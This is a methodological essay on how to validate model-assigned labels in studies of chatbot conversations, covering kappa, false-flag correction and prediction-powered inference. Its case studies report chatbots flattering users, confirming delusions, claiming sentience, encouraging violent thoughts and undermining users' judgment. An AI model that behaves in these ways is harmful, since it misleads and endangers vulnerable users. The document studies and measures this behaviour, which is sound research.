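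These results come from crowdworkers using a codebook of 20 labels, so they do not show how far Huang and colleagues' 98.8% would fall. The blind test suggested above for Clio's summaries would work here too, as long as the person comparing the two lists of values doesn't know which one came from the model. Alternatively, annotators could code each reply into the 26 middle-level clusters, where synonyms are less of a problem.

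A simpler addition would be a control in which annotators sometimes saw a list that the model had written for a different conversation about a similar task. A list such as "helpfulness, professionalism, clarity" fits almost any competent reply. If annotators accepted 98% of the real lists but also 70% of the lists from other conversations, most of the agreement would come from values general enough to fit most similar conversations.

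### The same check in a health-privacy audit

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) relied on label review for an audit of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Llama model read the users' messages, scored each conversation's privacy risk from 1 to 5, and sorted health disclosures into seven categories, such as symptoms or the name of a clinic. The model flagged 21.3% of the conversations as containing personal health information.

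The two authors independently reviewed 200 cases to see whether the model's label and written justification fitted their rubric. They agreed on whether the model was right in 188 cases (94%). After discussing the other 12, they concluded that the model had been right in 188 of the 200, also 94%.

The agreement between the reviewers could still be poor. If the 12 cases they disagreed about were the same 12 in which they finally ruled against the model, they never independently rejected the same label, and kappa is about 0. If instead they both initially rejected those 12 labels and disagreed about 12 others, kappa is about 0.64. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities. Publishing the four counts behind the 94% (both accept, both reject, and each reviewer rejecting alone) would let readers calculate kappa.

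The sample may also have left out conversations that the model marked as free of health information, because Zaman and Hoque drew it from across the seven health categories and those conversations may have no category. If so, the reviewers could not have found disclosures that the model missed. If the model missed disclosures in 5% of the 141,229 conversations it cleared, the true share would be about 25% rather than 21.3%. The 200 cases cannot support Zaman and Hoque's claims that the 94% applies to the whole collection and that the remaining errors are limited to confusion between symptoms and clinic locations.

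### When Claude writes a prayer

Huang and colleagues also found during their own validation that it can be hard to tell whether an extracted value is Claude's. When a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the model that extracts values may record "religious devotion". Blind coding would not settle this problem, because coders might all agree that the prayer expresses devotion and still disagree about whose value it is.

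Huang and colleagues count devotion as a value because it guides what Claude writes, which meets their definition. They also argue that Claude refuses requests it strongly disagrees with, so its willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance of the prayer's values. In their view, values show in practical choices as well as in declarations. Claude can be fair by presenting several sides of a dispute without announcing that fairness matters, and a count of only stated values would miss that. They also kept ordinary service values such as "helpfulness", because leaving them out would give an incomplete picture of how Claude behaves.

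"Values in the Wild" also acknowledges that accommodating a request is different from endorsing a viewpoint, and expresses doubt that Claude can be said to "hold" devotion. The distinction was harder to draw for real-world material, such as marketing copy, than for fiction. The response-type prompt too often produced the label "strong support" when a user had asked for persuasive text, because the task was to make the user's case compellingly.

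The argument from refusals is the weakest of these. Claude might write a prayer for one user and a speech against religion for another. Its willingness to write both shows that neither crosses its limits, and perhaps that it values accommodating people with different beliefs, but not that its own beliefs about religion changed between the two conversations.

Huang and colleagues addressed this problem in a side analysis of explicitly stated values, where they told the model to ignore text that expresses no more values than the user's instructions require. Their prompt for users' values has a similar exclusion for text that users share but didn't write, such as someone else's sermon pasted in for editing. The main prompt for Claude's values has neither exclusion, so devotion may be counted as Claude's value when Claude writes a sermon at a user's request.

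The same problem occurs outside religion. In one of the researchers' examples from the public WildChat conversations, a user asks a chatbot to shorten the title of a listing for an artificial dessert. The model attributes "clarity" and "efficiency" to both the user and the chatbot, and "helpfulness" and "practical competence" to the chatbot alone. The prompt for stated values returned "none". But any competent answer would have given the user the short, readable title they asked for.

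This affects the paper's finding about "mirroring", where the same value appears on both sides of a conversation. Claude mirrored a value in 20.1% of supportive exchanges where the user expressed one, but in only 1.2% of those where Claude strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues ask whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, but some of it may be neither. If a user asks for authentic-sounding copy and the model used to extract values labels Claude's response with "authenticity" for supplying it, the two sides match because of how the researchers defined a value. "Authenticity" was the most common user value, and it came up most in marketing, fiction and career materials.

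Findings about resistance are safer on this point, because a user who asks for hacking techniques has not asked Claude to express "ethical boundaries". They still carry some risk of circularity, though a smaller one, because the model is prompted to infer values from redirected requests, and ethical values are the obvious ones to infer from a refusal.

Researchers could separate Claude's values from the content it produces by varying the request. For example, they could ask for a prayer, a humanist reading and a speech against religion, all for the same funeral. Values that change with the request should be attributed to the request. If Claude adds comfort for the bereaved to all three without being asked, there is a better case for attributing that value to Claude. For real conversations, the codebook could have separate entries for values in the requested text, values in choices the user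 left open, and values Claude states in its own voice. Blind coders could then test whether people can reliably tell these apart, though they may well find the second category difficult.

### Follow-up studies

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* replaced the free list with a fixed list of 339 values, which researchers made by grouping the 3,307 by hand. Claude marked each of the 339 as present or absent in 309,815 subjective conversations, split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. Researchers then used software to find values that tended to occur together. This produced four axes, including one from deference to caution and one from warmth to rigor.

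A fixed list makes counting more consistent, but with 339 decisions per conversation, even a low error rate could distort the counts. If Claude marked 1% of absent values as present, it would add an average of about three false values per conversation, while the first study found only four values per conversation in total.

Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to such errors, because mistakes that affect all models equally cancel out. Anthropic also controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the analysis mostly compares prayers with other prayers. This helps with the prayer problem, but it can't establish how strongly any model values religious devotion.

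The differences between models were real but small. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Together the four axes accounted for 15% of the variation.

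The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. To check the method, Anthropic's researchers reviewed output manually and tested for language bias on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but they could not rule out remaining bias. Claude was found to be warmest in Hindi and Arabic, but Sonnet might have labeled ordinary politeness in those languages as warmth. A better test would have native speakers code the original replies blind, since a translated English reply may lack the polite forms that Claude uses when it writes in Hindi.

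As further evidence, Anthropic says the profiles match how staff and users describe the models. Sonnet 4.6 has a reputation for warmth, and Opus 4.7 for hedging. The Decoder notes that this is not an independent check, because Anthropic had already described the models in similar terms. An easy way to make it independent would be to ask people who know the models but haven't seen the results to match unlabeled profiles to model names. With three models, someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in six, so the test would need many people or more models.

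Other researchers have asked models fixed questions, which removes the differences in what users ask for. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) presented 55 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, to Claude Sonnet as both direct questions and requests for advice. This allows a check on convergent validity, because a value that appears in the survey answers should also appear in the advice.

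*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* tests predictive validity. It uses 43,960 questions that each give a model a chance to express two competing values, drawn from a list of 3,302 based on Huang and colleagues' work. A grader scores how strongly each reply expresses each value, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. This method gives every value a strength s, so that

P(a wins over b) = sₐ / (sₐ + s_b)

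If "copyright respect" has a strength of 3 and "dramatic craft" a strength of 1, the model should favor copyright in 75% of the questions where the two conflict. The rankings predicted how models behaved on separate test questions unrelated to safety, but not consistently. A forecast of model behavior based on a value profile therefore needs to be tested directly, even when reviewers agree closely with the labels.

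## Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations: measuring rare behavior

The most common values that Huang and colleagues counted appeared in about a fifth of the conversations they studied, so a few hundred wrong labels would barely change the result. But when a behavior occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, that many wrong labels can outnumber the real cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues faced this problem in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be undermining its users' judgment.

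### Seven ratings on a four-level scale

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above conservation, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

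Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation counts if it could have led to one of these harms, whether or not it did. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

| Rating | Type | What a severe case looks like |
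|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Potential | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgment distortion | Potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot |
| Action distortion | Potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |
| Authority projection | Factor | The user submits to the chatbot as a master or a god |
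| Attachment | Factor | The user's sense of identity depends on the chatbot |
| Reliance and dependency | Factor | The user cannot function without the chatbot |
| Vulnerability | Factor | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger |

Each rating is none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, letting a mistaken statistic pass is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and agreeing that the government is plotting against the user is severe.

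Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as ordinary coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then gave each one the seven ratings. Where it found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. Clio's clustering produced descriptions of what the rated conversations had in common.

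Opus rated 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential for reality distortion. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each exceeded 0.01%. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one conversation in 300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. It found no signs of actual value judgment distortion.

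Sharma and colleagues warn that their method cannot give high-precision estimates, but note that a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases in 100 million daily conversations. The reliability of that number depends on how well the ratings match human judgment.

### Fifty conversations and one labeler

To test the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. The conversations were in English and came from users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Since severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues included many conversations that an initial classifier had rated severe.

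Opus gave exactly the same rating as the person for 74.3% of the labels and was within one level for 96.3%. The main text reports only the second result, as "over 95%". On a four-level scale, this is an easy test. A classifier that answered "mild" every time would be within one level whenever the person chose none, mild or moderate, so

score for always answering "mild" = 1 − share of labels that are severe

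Sharma and colleagues don't publish the share of labels that were severe. It may be fairly low even in a sample chosen for severe cases, because a conversation with severe attachment can be "none" on most of the other scales. If each of the 50 conversations were severe on exactly one scale, 14% of the labels would be severe, and always answering "mild" would score 86%, only 10 points below Opus's 96%. On ordinary traffic, always answering "mild" for reality distortion would score about 99.9%.

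The test also misses confusion between moderate and severe, the error that matters most for the headline rates. Opus rated about 7,200 conversations as moderate or severe for reality distortion. If it had rated all of them severe, the reported rate would have been 0.48% instead of 0.076%. The extra 6,000 or so severe labels would still count as within one level if a person would have rated those conversations moderate.

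Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as the person 75.7% of the time, slightly more often than Opus, but it was within one level less often (90.3%). Sharma and colleagues chose Opus for its higher within-one-level agreement, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid gross errors. To count severe cases, they would need to know which model separates moderate from severe where people do, and they can't tell from either figure. A table of the person's labels against the model's, one for each scale, would show this. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales would also help, because a classifier that always answers "mild" scores no better than chance on it.

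With a single labeler, we can't tell whether another person would assign the same labels, and blind coders of similar concepts often disagree. Each scale also has only 50 labels, so even if a third of them were severe, the test of severe reality distortion would rest on about 17 conversations.

### What the screen removes

Conversations that Haiku removed never reached Opus, so any real cases among them are missing from the results. To estimate how many were missed, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations from the feedback data. Haiku had kept 88% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale.

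The 88% measures how far Haiku agrees with Opus, so it cannot reveal anything both Claude models might overlook, such as flattery in polite language. If the screen were the only source of missed cases, the loss would be small, since dividing 0.076% by 0.88 gives 0.086%, and the screen loses fewer severe cases than mild ones. But if Opus finds 80% of the cases that careful coders would find, the two steps together would find about 70% (0.88 × 0.80).

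The main study also applied the screen to different material. The screen removed 78% of the feedback conversations but almost 93% of the December traffic. Much of the difference probably comes from the larger share of technical work in ordinary traffic, since such work contains few relevant cases. Nobody has measured what share of the relevant cases in that traffic the screen keeps.

### Correcting a small percentage for false flags

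The following correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, shows how much of a reported rate could come from false flags. It needs two error measures. Sensitivity (se) is another name for recall. Specificity (sp) is the share of negative conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true rate, the rate of flags q is

q = p × se + (1 − p) × (1 − sp)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for p gives

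p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Sharma and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity for severe cases, so the table uses an assumed sensitivity of 90% and three possible values for specificity.

| Specificity | Severe reality distortion (reported: 0.076%) | Severe vulnerability (reported: about 0.33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.084% | 0.37% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 0.36% |
| 99.95% | 0.029% | 0.31% |

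Lowering specificity by 0.04 percentage points cuts the estimate for reality distortion by more than half, but barely changes the estimate for vulnerability, which is more common. At a specificity of 99.924%, false flags alone would account for the entire 0.076% of conversations flagged for reality distortion. The 95% interval for that figure, which accounts only for sampling error, runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. Sampling more conversations would narrow this interval but would not make the classifier more accurate.

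Establishing specificity this precisely with a separate set of hand-labeled conversations takes a lot of reading. Suppose coders confirm that n conversations are negative, and the classifier flags none of them. If its true false-flag rate were 0.01%, the chance of this result would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 30,000. At two minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours. A single false flag would raise the number of conversations needed to about 47,000.

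The screen reduces the number of negatives that need checking. A conversation that Haiku removes can't become a false flag, so all false flags must come from the 7.35% of conversations it keeps. An overall false-flag rate of 0.01% would be a rate of 0.136% among those conversations, and about 2,200 negatives with no false flags are enough to rule out a rate that high.

An even easier check is to read a sample of the flagged conversations. With the same assumed sensitivity, about 87% of the severe flags would be correct if specificity were 99.99%, but only 34% if it were 99.95%. Reading 100 of these conversations, chosen at random, would easily distinguish the two cases. Sharma and colleagues let nobody read the December transcripts, but a few authorized staff could read that many with little loss of privacy.

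The study contains some evidence of false flags. Opus flagged 539 conversations as moderate or severe for authority projection, where the user places the chatbot above themselves. In the second most common type of these conversations, the user did the opposite and required Claude to call them "Master". Under the codebook, such conversations should be rated "none". Sharma and colleagues noticed the mistake by reading cluster descriptions and attribute it to the classifier's limitations. The test on 50 conversations had not revealed the problem, since authority projection was one of the scales with the highest exact agreement.

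The ratings of actual harm have even less support. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the model agreed with them on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false flags would have wrongly flagged many conversations in the larger dataset, whereas theirs flagged only 0.048% of them. This shows that the classifier wrongly flags at most about 0.048% of negative conversations, but all of its flags could still be wrong. To show that most are right, someone would have to read a sample of flags that weren't used to write the prompts.

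### Why recall requires sampling negatives

Reading only the flagged conversations leaves recall unmeasured. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of how people question chatbots, shows how much that can matter. Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. A Qwen model labeled each message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?"), challenging it, or none of these. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the messages that fit one of the three categories.

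Biswas and Lin chose 650 cases by the model's label, and one coder reviewed them without seeing the labels. The coder agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. These figures measure precision, and Biswas and Lin acknowledge that recall remains unknown.

The share of checks and challenges that the model found could be quite low. The coder agreed with only 81% of the "accepting" labels. The model gave that label to about 263,000 messages, so roughly 50,000 are probably wrong. If all of these were really checks or challenges, the model found only about two-thirds of the true cases, but if none were, it missed very few. The published figures include how often the coder rejected "accepting", but not which label the coder would have given instead. Publishing those corrections, if the coder recorded them, would narrow the range considerably.

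Correcting for precision alone can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Biswas and Lin also used word patterns to detect answers that refer to research, experts or reports, and found them in 31.9% of qualifying pairs. About 67% of a small sample of detections were correct, which leaves 21.4%. But the true rate is

p = q × precision / recall

If the patterns find only half of such answers, the true rate is 43%, well above the original figure. Biswas and Lin therefore present 21.4% only as the share of correct detections.

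As a next step, they propose having at least two coders label a sample of positive and negative cases, with extra borderline ones, without seeing the model's answers. For a rare behavior, choosing the negatives purely at random would waste most of the effort, so it is better to read more heavily where missed cases are likely and weight the results accordingly. The table applies this to severe reality distortion, using group sizes from Sharma and colleagues but invented reading results.

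| Group | Conversations | Read | Severe | Estimated severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated severe | 1,140 | 200 | 150 | 855 |
| Rated moderate | 6,060 | 300 | 15 | 303 |
| Rated mild or none | 103,033 | 500 | 1 | 206 |
| Removed by the screen | 1,389,164 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 1,364 cases, or 0.091% of all conversations. This is higher than the reported 0.076%, even though a quarter of the severe flags were wrong. Recall would be 63% (855 / 1,364).

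The last row is the weak point. Finding no cases among 1,000 removed conversations only shows that the rate in the removed set is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 4,200 cases in 1.39 million conversations, three times the estimated total. To get a tighter limit, auditors could have a model from another company search the removed conversations with a very lenient prompt, then read more of the conversations it flags. They should also keep reading a random sample of the rest, since the second model will miss some cases too.

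### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Statisticians have developed general methods for correcting a large set of machine labels with a small set of human labels. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) propose one, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They built it for researchers who label texts and then analyze the labels, for example by comparing how often men and women post hate speech.

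They support the correction with a simulation in which the machine labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. More data would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong value. The errors are most harmful when they are more common in one group than another. For example, if Opus mistakes ordinary sympathy for distortion, its labels will exaggerate the difference in distortion between conversations about relationships and those about software.

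The method works as follows:

1. A model labels every text.
2. Researchers choose some texts at random for experts to label. They may choose some kinds of text more often than others, but they must know each text's probability of selection, π, and it must be above zero.
3. They train a second model on the expert labels to predict what an expert would say about any text. To avoid testing it on its own training data, they split the texts into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
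4. They calculate a corrected value for every text.
5. They use the corrected values in place of labels to calculate an average or run a regression.

The corrected value is

Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π) × (Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the prediction, Y is the expert's label, and R is 1 if an expert read the text and 0 otherwise. For unread texts, the corrected value is the prediction. For texts an expert read, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied by the number of texts each expert label represents.

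In the invented example, coders read 300 of the 6,060 conversations rated moderate, so 1/π is 20.2. If the second model badly overestimates the risk and gives every conversation a 20% chance of being severe, each unread conversation gets a value of 0.2. Each of the 15 that coders found severe gets 0.2 + 20.2 × 0.8 = 16.36, and each of the other 285 gets 0.2 − 20.2 × 0.2 = −3.84. These values make no sense for a single conversation, but their average over all 6,060 is 0.05, which matches the coders' 15 out of 300, so the human labels have completely removed the model's error.

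Egami and colleagues prove that with large enough samples the method gives valid intervals even if the machine labels are badly biased. Better machine labels only make the intervals narrower. But the second step requires that every conversation have a chance of selection. The 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues' labeler read came from feedback data, so most of the December conversations had no such chance. Labels from that source cannot correct the December rates, however many there are.

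Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same idea in a form that is easier to calculate. To estimate an average, they take the model's average over the N unread texts and subtract its average error on the n texts that people labeled:

estimate = mean of f over N texts − mean of (f − Y) over n texts

Here f is the model's label. Suppose a grader flags 12% of 100,000 conversations as sycophantic. In a random sample of 1,000 others, it flags 125 while coders flag 95, so it overestimates by 3 percentage points. The corrected rate is 9%. The 95% interval is

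estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Because N is so large, the interval's width depends almost entirely on the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 40 of the 1,000 conversations and missed 10, the interval is ±1.4 points, compared with ±1.8 points using only the coders' labels. Adding the grader's labels therefore narrows the interval as much as about 700 more human labels would.

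Now suppose the grader wrongly flagged 60 and missed 30. Its overall rate is still 3 points too high, but the interval is now slightly wider than it would be without the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to fix this by multiplying the grader's labels by a number λ wherever they appear in the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

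The gain can still be disappointing. When there are far more unread texts than labeled ones and λ has its best value, n human labels are worth

n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the grader's labels and the coders'. If the two flag equally often, r is the same as Cohen's kappa. With a kappa of 0.5, 1,000 human labels do the work of 1,333. With 0.7, which is what Gupta and colleagues' grader scored, they do the work of about 1,960. It takes a kappa of 0.9 to reach 5,000. For many concepts that people find hard to judge, an audit of a million conversations would therefore be little more precise than the few hundred or thousand that people read. That is a reason to spend more on coding, but not a reason to skip the correction, because the uncorrected percentage only looks more precise.

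Simple random samples also work poorly for rare behavior. If the true rate is 0.076%, a sample of 1,000 conversations has nearly a 50% chance of containing no severe cases, and the usual confidence interval then means very little. Auditors would need to read more conversations from some groups, as in the table above, and weight the labels accordingly. Egami and colleagues' method allows for this.

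Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct. Labels from label review would understate the grader's errors, so the correction would leave some of the grader's bias in the final percentage.

### One model rating both sides of a correlation

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more severe amplifying factors more often showed disempowerment potential or signs of actual harm. They take this as support for treating the factors as warning signs. Some of the relationship is probably real, because people in crisis have good reasons to seek guidance. But Opus rated both the factors and the outcomes from the same transcripts, and any mistake that affects both ratings will create a correlation.

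Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations involve a vulnerable user, 1,000 involve distorted beliefs, and the two are unrelated. About 10 conversations would involve both by chance. Suppose the model also wrongly flags 500 melodramatic but harmless conversations, perhaps fiction, for both. It would then flag distortion in 34% of the conversations it labeled vulnerable (510 of 1,500) and in 1% of the rest. The two would appear strongly related when they are not, even though the model was wrong about only 0.5% of the conversations.

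The codebook adds to the problem by counting similar phrases toward both a factor and an outcome, so some factors and outcomes would be correlated even if every label were correct. For example, "I trust your judgment more than mine" is a sign of severe value judgment distortion, and "I trust your judgment over mine" is a sign of authority projection. A user's regret that they "keep coming back" to Claude can count as actual action distortion, and in an example of moderate dependency, a user apologizes in almost the same words.

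To test the relationship, researchers could remove the shared phrases and have one group of coders rate the factors and another rate the outcomes. For vulnerability and reality distortion, they could also give each group a different part of the transcript. One group would read only the user's messages and judge how vulnerable the user is. The other would read the transcript without the user's emotional disclosures and judge whether Claude confirmed a false belief. Dividing the transcript would work less well for authority projection and value judgment distortion, because both depend on how the user defers to Claude.

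Design-based supervised learning doesn't solve this in its basic form, because it assumes that only the outcome is measured from the text and that the other variables are known. A conversation's topic might be known well enough, but a model's rating of vulnerability can't be treated as known. People would have to label both the outcome and vulnerability in the same sample of conversations.

### What a trend in feedback data can show

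Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used feedback data to look for changes over a longer period. They applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

This does not show that Claude became more disempowering, because people choose when to press the feedback button and their reasons may have changed. Suppose that in one month 6,000 people complain about broken code and 4,000 give feedback on personal conversations. If 5% of the personal conversations and none of the others show disempowerment potential, the overall rate is 2%. If better models then halve the number of complaints about code, the rate rises to 2.9%, even though the personal conversations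 have not changed.

Software's share of the feedback fell and the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84%, both signs of such a shift. But disempowerment potential also rose within the high-risk domains, so a change in the mix of topics cannot explain the whole trend. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose problems, or that more vulnerable people may have begun to give feedback. They also note that the increase was gradual, which a new model alone would not explain.

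They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others. This pattern held across domains, so the mix of topics does not explain it. But each user saw only one version of the conversation, so someone who liked having Claude take their side against a partner might have liked a more balanced reply just as much.

Researchers could separate changes in Claude from changes in its users by running an older and a newer model on the same conversations. They would take conversations from each month, with the users' permission, and cut each one off just before one of Claude's replies. Each model would write the next reply, and coders would rate the replies without knowing the model or the month. If the newer model scored worse on the same conversations, Claude's behavior would be at least part of the explanation. If both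 models scored worse on the later conversations, the cause would be a change in what users brought to Claude or in which users pressed the feedback button.

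## Chat-log studies with blind human coding

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) could read every conversation because users or their families had handed over the logs, whereas Sharma and colleagues let nobody read the December conversations they counted. The logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports people in this position. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

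The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so their percentages describe these 19 people and not chatbot users in general. Two of the 19 account for almost half of all the messages. To keep these two from dominating the results, the researchers averaged the main percentages across participants, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415. By this measure, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

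### From 53 codes to 28

Five of the researchers read samples from all the logs and three logs in full. They listed recurring themes, drew on clinical questionnaires about psychosis, and refined the list with a psychiatrist on the team. They then labeled some messages by hand, had a model label the same ones, and rewrote the codes' definitions wherever the labels differed. After three rounds, 28 of the original 53 codes remained. These include a user expressing suicidal thoughts, a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user's ideas.

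The definitions are unusually detailed, each with exclusions and examples, including near misses. Song lyrics about suicide, for instance, do not count as suicidal thoughts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored that message from 0 to 10 on each code. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match. The threshold was 9 for codes about harm and a few others, which should reduce false flags but miss more cases.

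To check the results, they drew, for each code, ten messages that the model had flagged and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three raters, all co-authors who knew the codebook well, labeled each message without seeing the model's label. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.613, and the model's Cohen's kappa against their majority was 0.566. Because the raters had no suggested answer to accept, these numbers are stronger evidence than the 98.8% that label review produced for "Values in the Wild", even though they look much worse.

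The random half of the sample is the better guide to the paper's percentages. The model flagged 49 of those 280 messages, and the majority of raters confirmed only 19 of the flags (39%). The raters flagged 25 of the 280. Averaged over the 28 codes, the model's rate was about twice the raters' (17.5% against 8.9%), although the gap will vary widely between codes.

| Code | Fleiss' kappa among raters | Model's flags confirmed by the majority |
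|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 0.79 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.88 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance | 0.17 | 4 of 13 |

The model did badly on the last two codes, but for different reasons. The raters almost always agreed about whether a chatbot was facilitating violence, so a better prompt or a stronger model might fix the model's mistakes on that code. They rarely agreed about when a chatbot was attributing grand significance, so it is unclear what the right answer would be, and a better model would not help much. These figures are rough because there were only 20 messages per code, but they cast doubt on the paper's finding that chatbots attributed grand significance in 37.5% of their messages.

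### Reading every flagged message

Two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged for the two most sensitive user codes and discussed each disagreement. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Moore and colleagues used only the confirmed messages in their analyses. Without this review, they would have overcounted messages expressing violent thoughts by more than 60%.

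The blind test showed little sign of this, since the majority confirmed 8 of its 10 violent-thought flags. If the true rate is 62%, about one in five samples of ten will contain at least 8 correct flags. Reading all 214 flagged messages removed this sampling uncertainty and probably took a day or two.

It could not recover the messages that the model missed, which the paper acknowledges may include euphemisms for suicide. Such messages are too rare for a random sample of ten per code to show how many there are, so it is safest to treat 69 and 82 as minimum counts.

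The researchers report no similar review of the chatbots' replies, although one of their most alarming findings depends on those replies. They write that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases (one passage gives 17%). This finding relies on the code for facilitating violence, and raters confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for that code. Flags right after a confirmed violent message are probably correct more often than that. Still, the model flagged only 179 messages as facilitating violence and 106 as facilitating self-harm, so the researchers could have checked them all in about the same time as the review they did report.

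### Did the chatbot complete the task if the user only said "Hi"?

Blind coding can also show that a classifier is measuring the wrong thing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied how about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed their habits over six months. GPT-4o-mini labeled each conversation by whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, partially completed it, or not completed it. To test these labels, both authors independently coded 300 conversations from WildChat, 100 for each of the model's labels, without seeing the labels.

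The two authors agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both coded, for a kappa of 0.25. They traced much of the disagreement to conversations with no real task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. One author tended to mark these as not completed and the other as completed, a combination of labels that accounts for 51 of their 97 disagreements. If a written rule had settled all 51, kappa would have been about 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which label the rule required.

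The model also tended to mark such conversations as not completed. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that this label mostly reflected how concrete the request was, and they treated "completion" as a proxy for that. Their finding that people who used Copilot on more days had more completed conversations may therefore mean only that these users make clearer requests, not that they get better help. Label review could easily have missed the problem, because "not completed" looks like a reasonable label for a conversation in which the user only said "Hi".

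The paper also estimates that the two authors would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of ordinary WildChat conversations, where "completed" is by far the most common label. The 81% is less reassuring than it sounds, because that author agreed with only 13% of the model's "not completed" labels. A classifier that labeled every conversation "completed" would have matched the same author on 84% of the test sample, compared with 39% for GPT-4o-mini.

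The test also used WildChat, but the main results are about Copilot, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that the two groups of users differ sharply. The model's error rate on Copilot conversations is therefore unknown.

### Noisy labels and differences between groups

Some researchers accept a weak classifier because they only want to compare groups. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a chatbot and told some of them it was a better or worse model than it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled each message they sent as collaborative (building on the chatbot's last reply) or directive (just telling it to do something). On an acronym-writing task, people who thought they had a weaker model sent more collaborative messages.

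Three annotators labeled 100 of the messages. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.506, but the classifier's kappa against their consensus was only 0.269. Morabito and colleagues argue that this low agreement does not threaten their result. They reason that the classifier had no information about what each person had been told, so its errors were the same in every group and could only make the difference look smaller.

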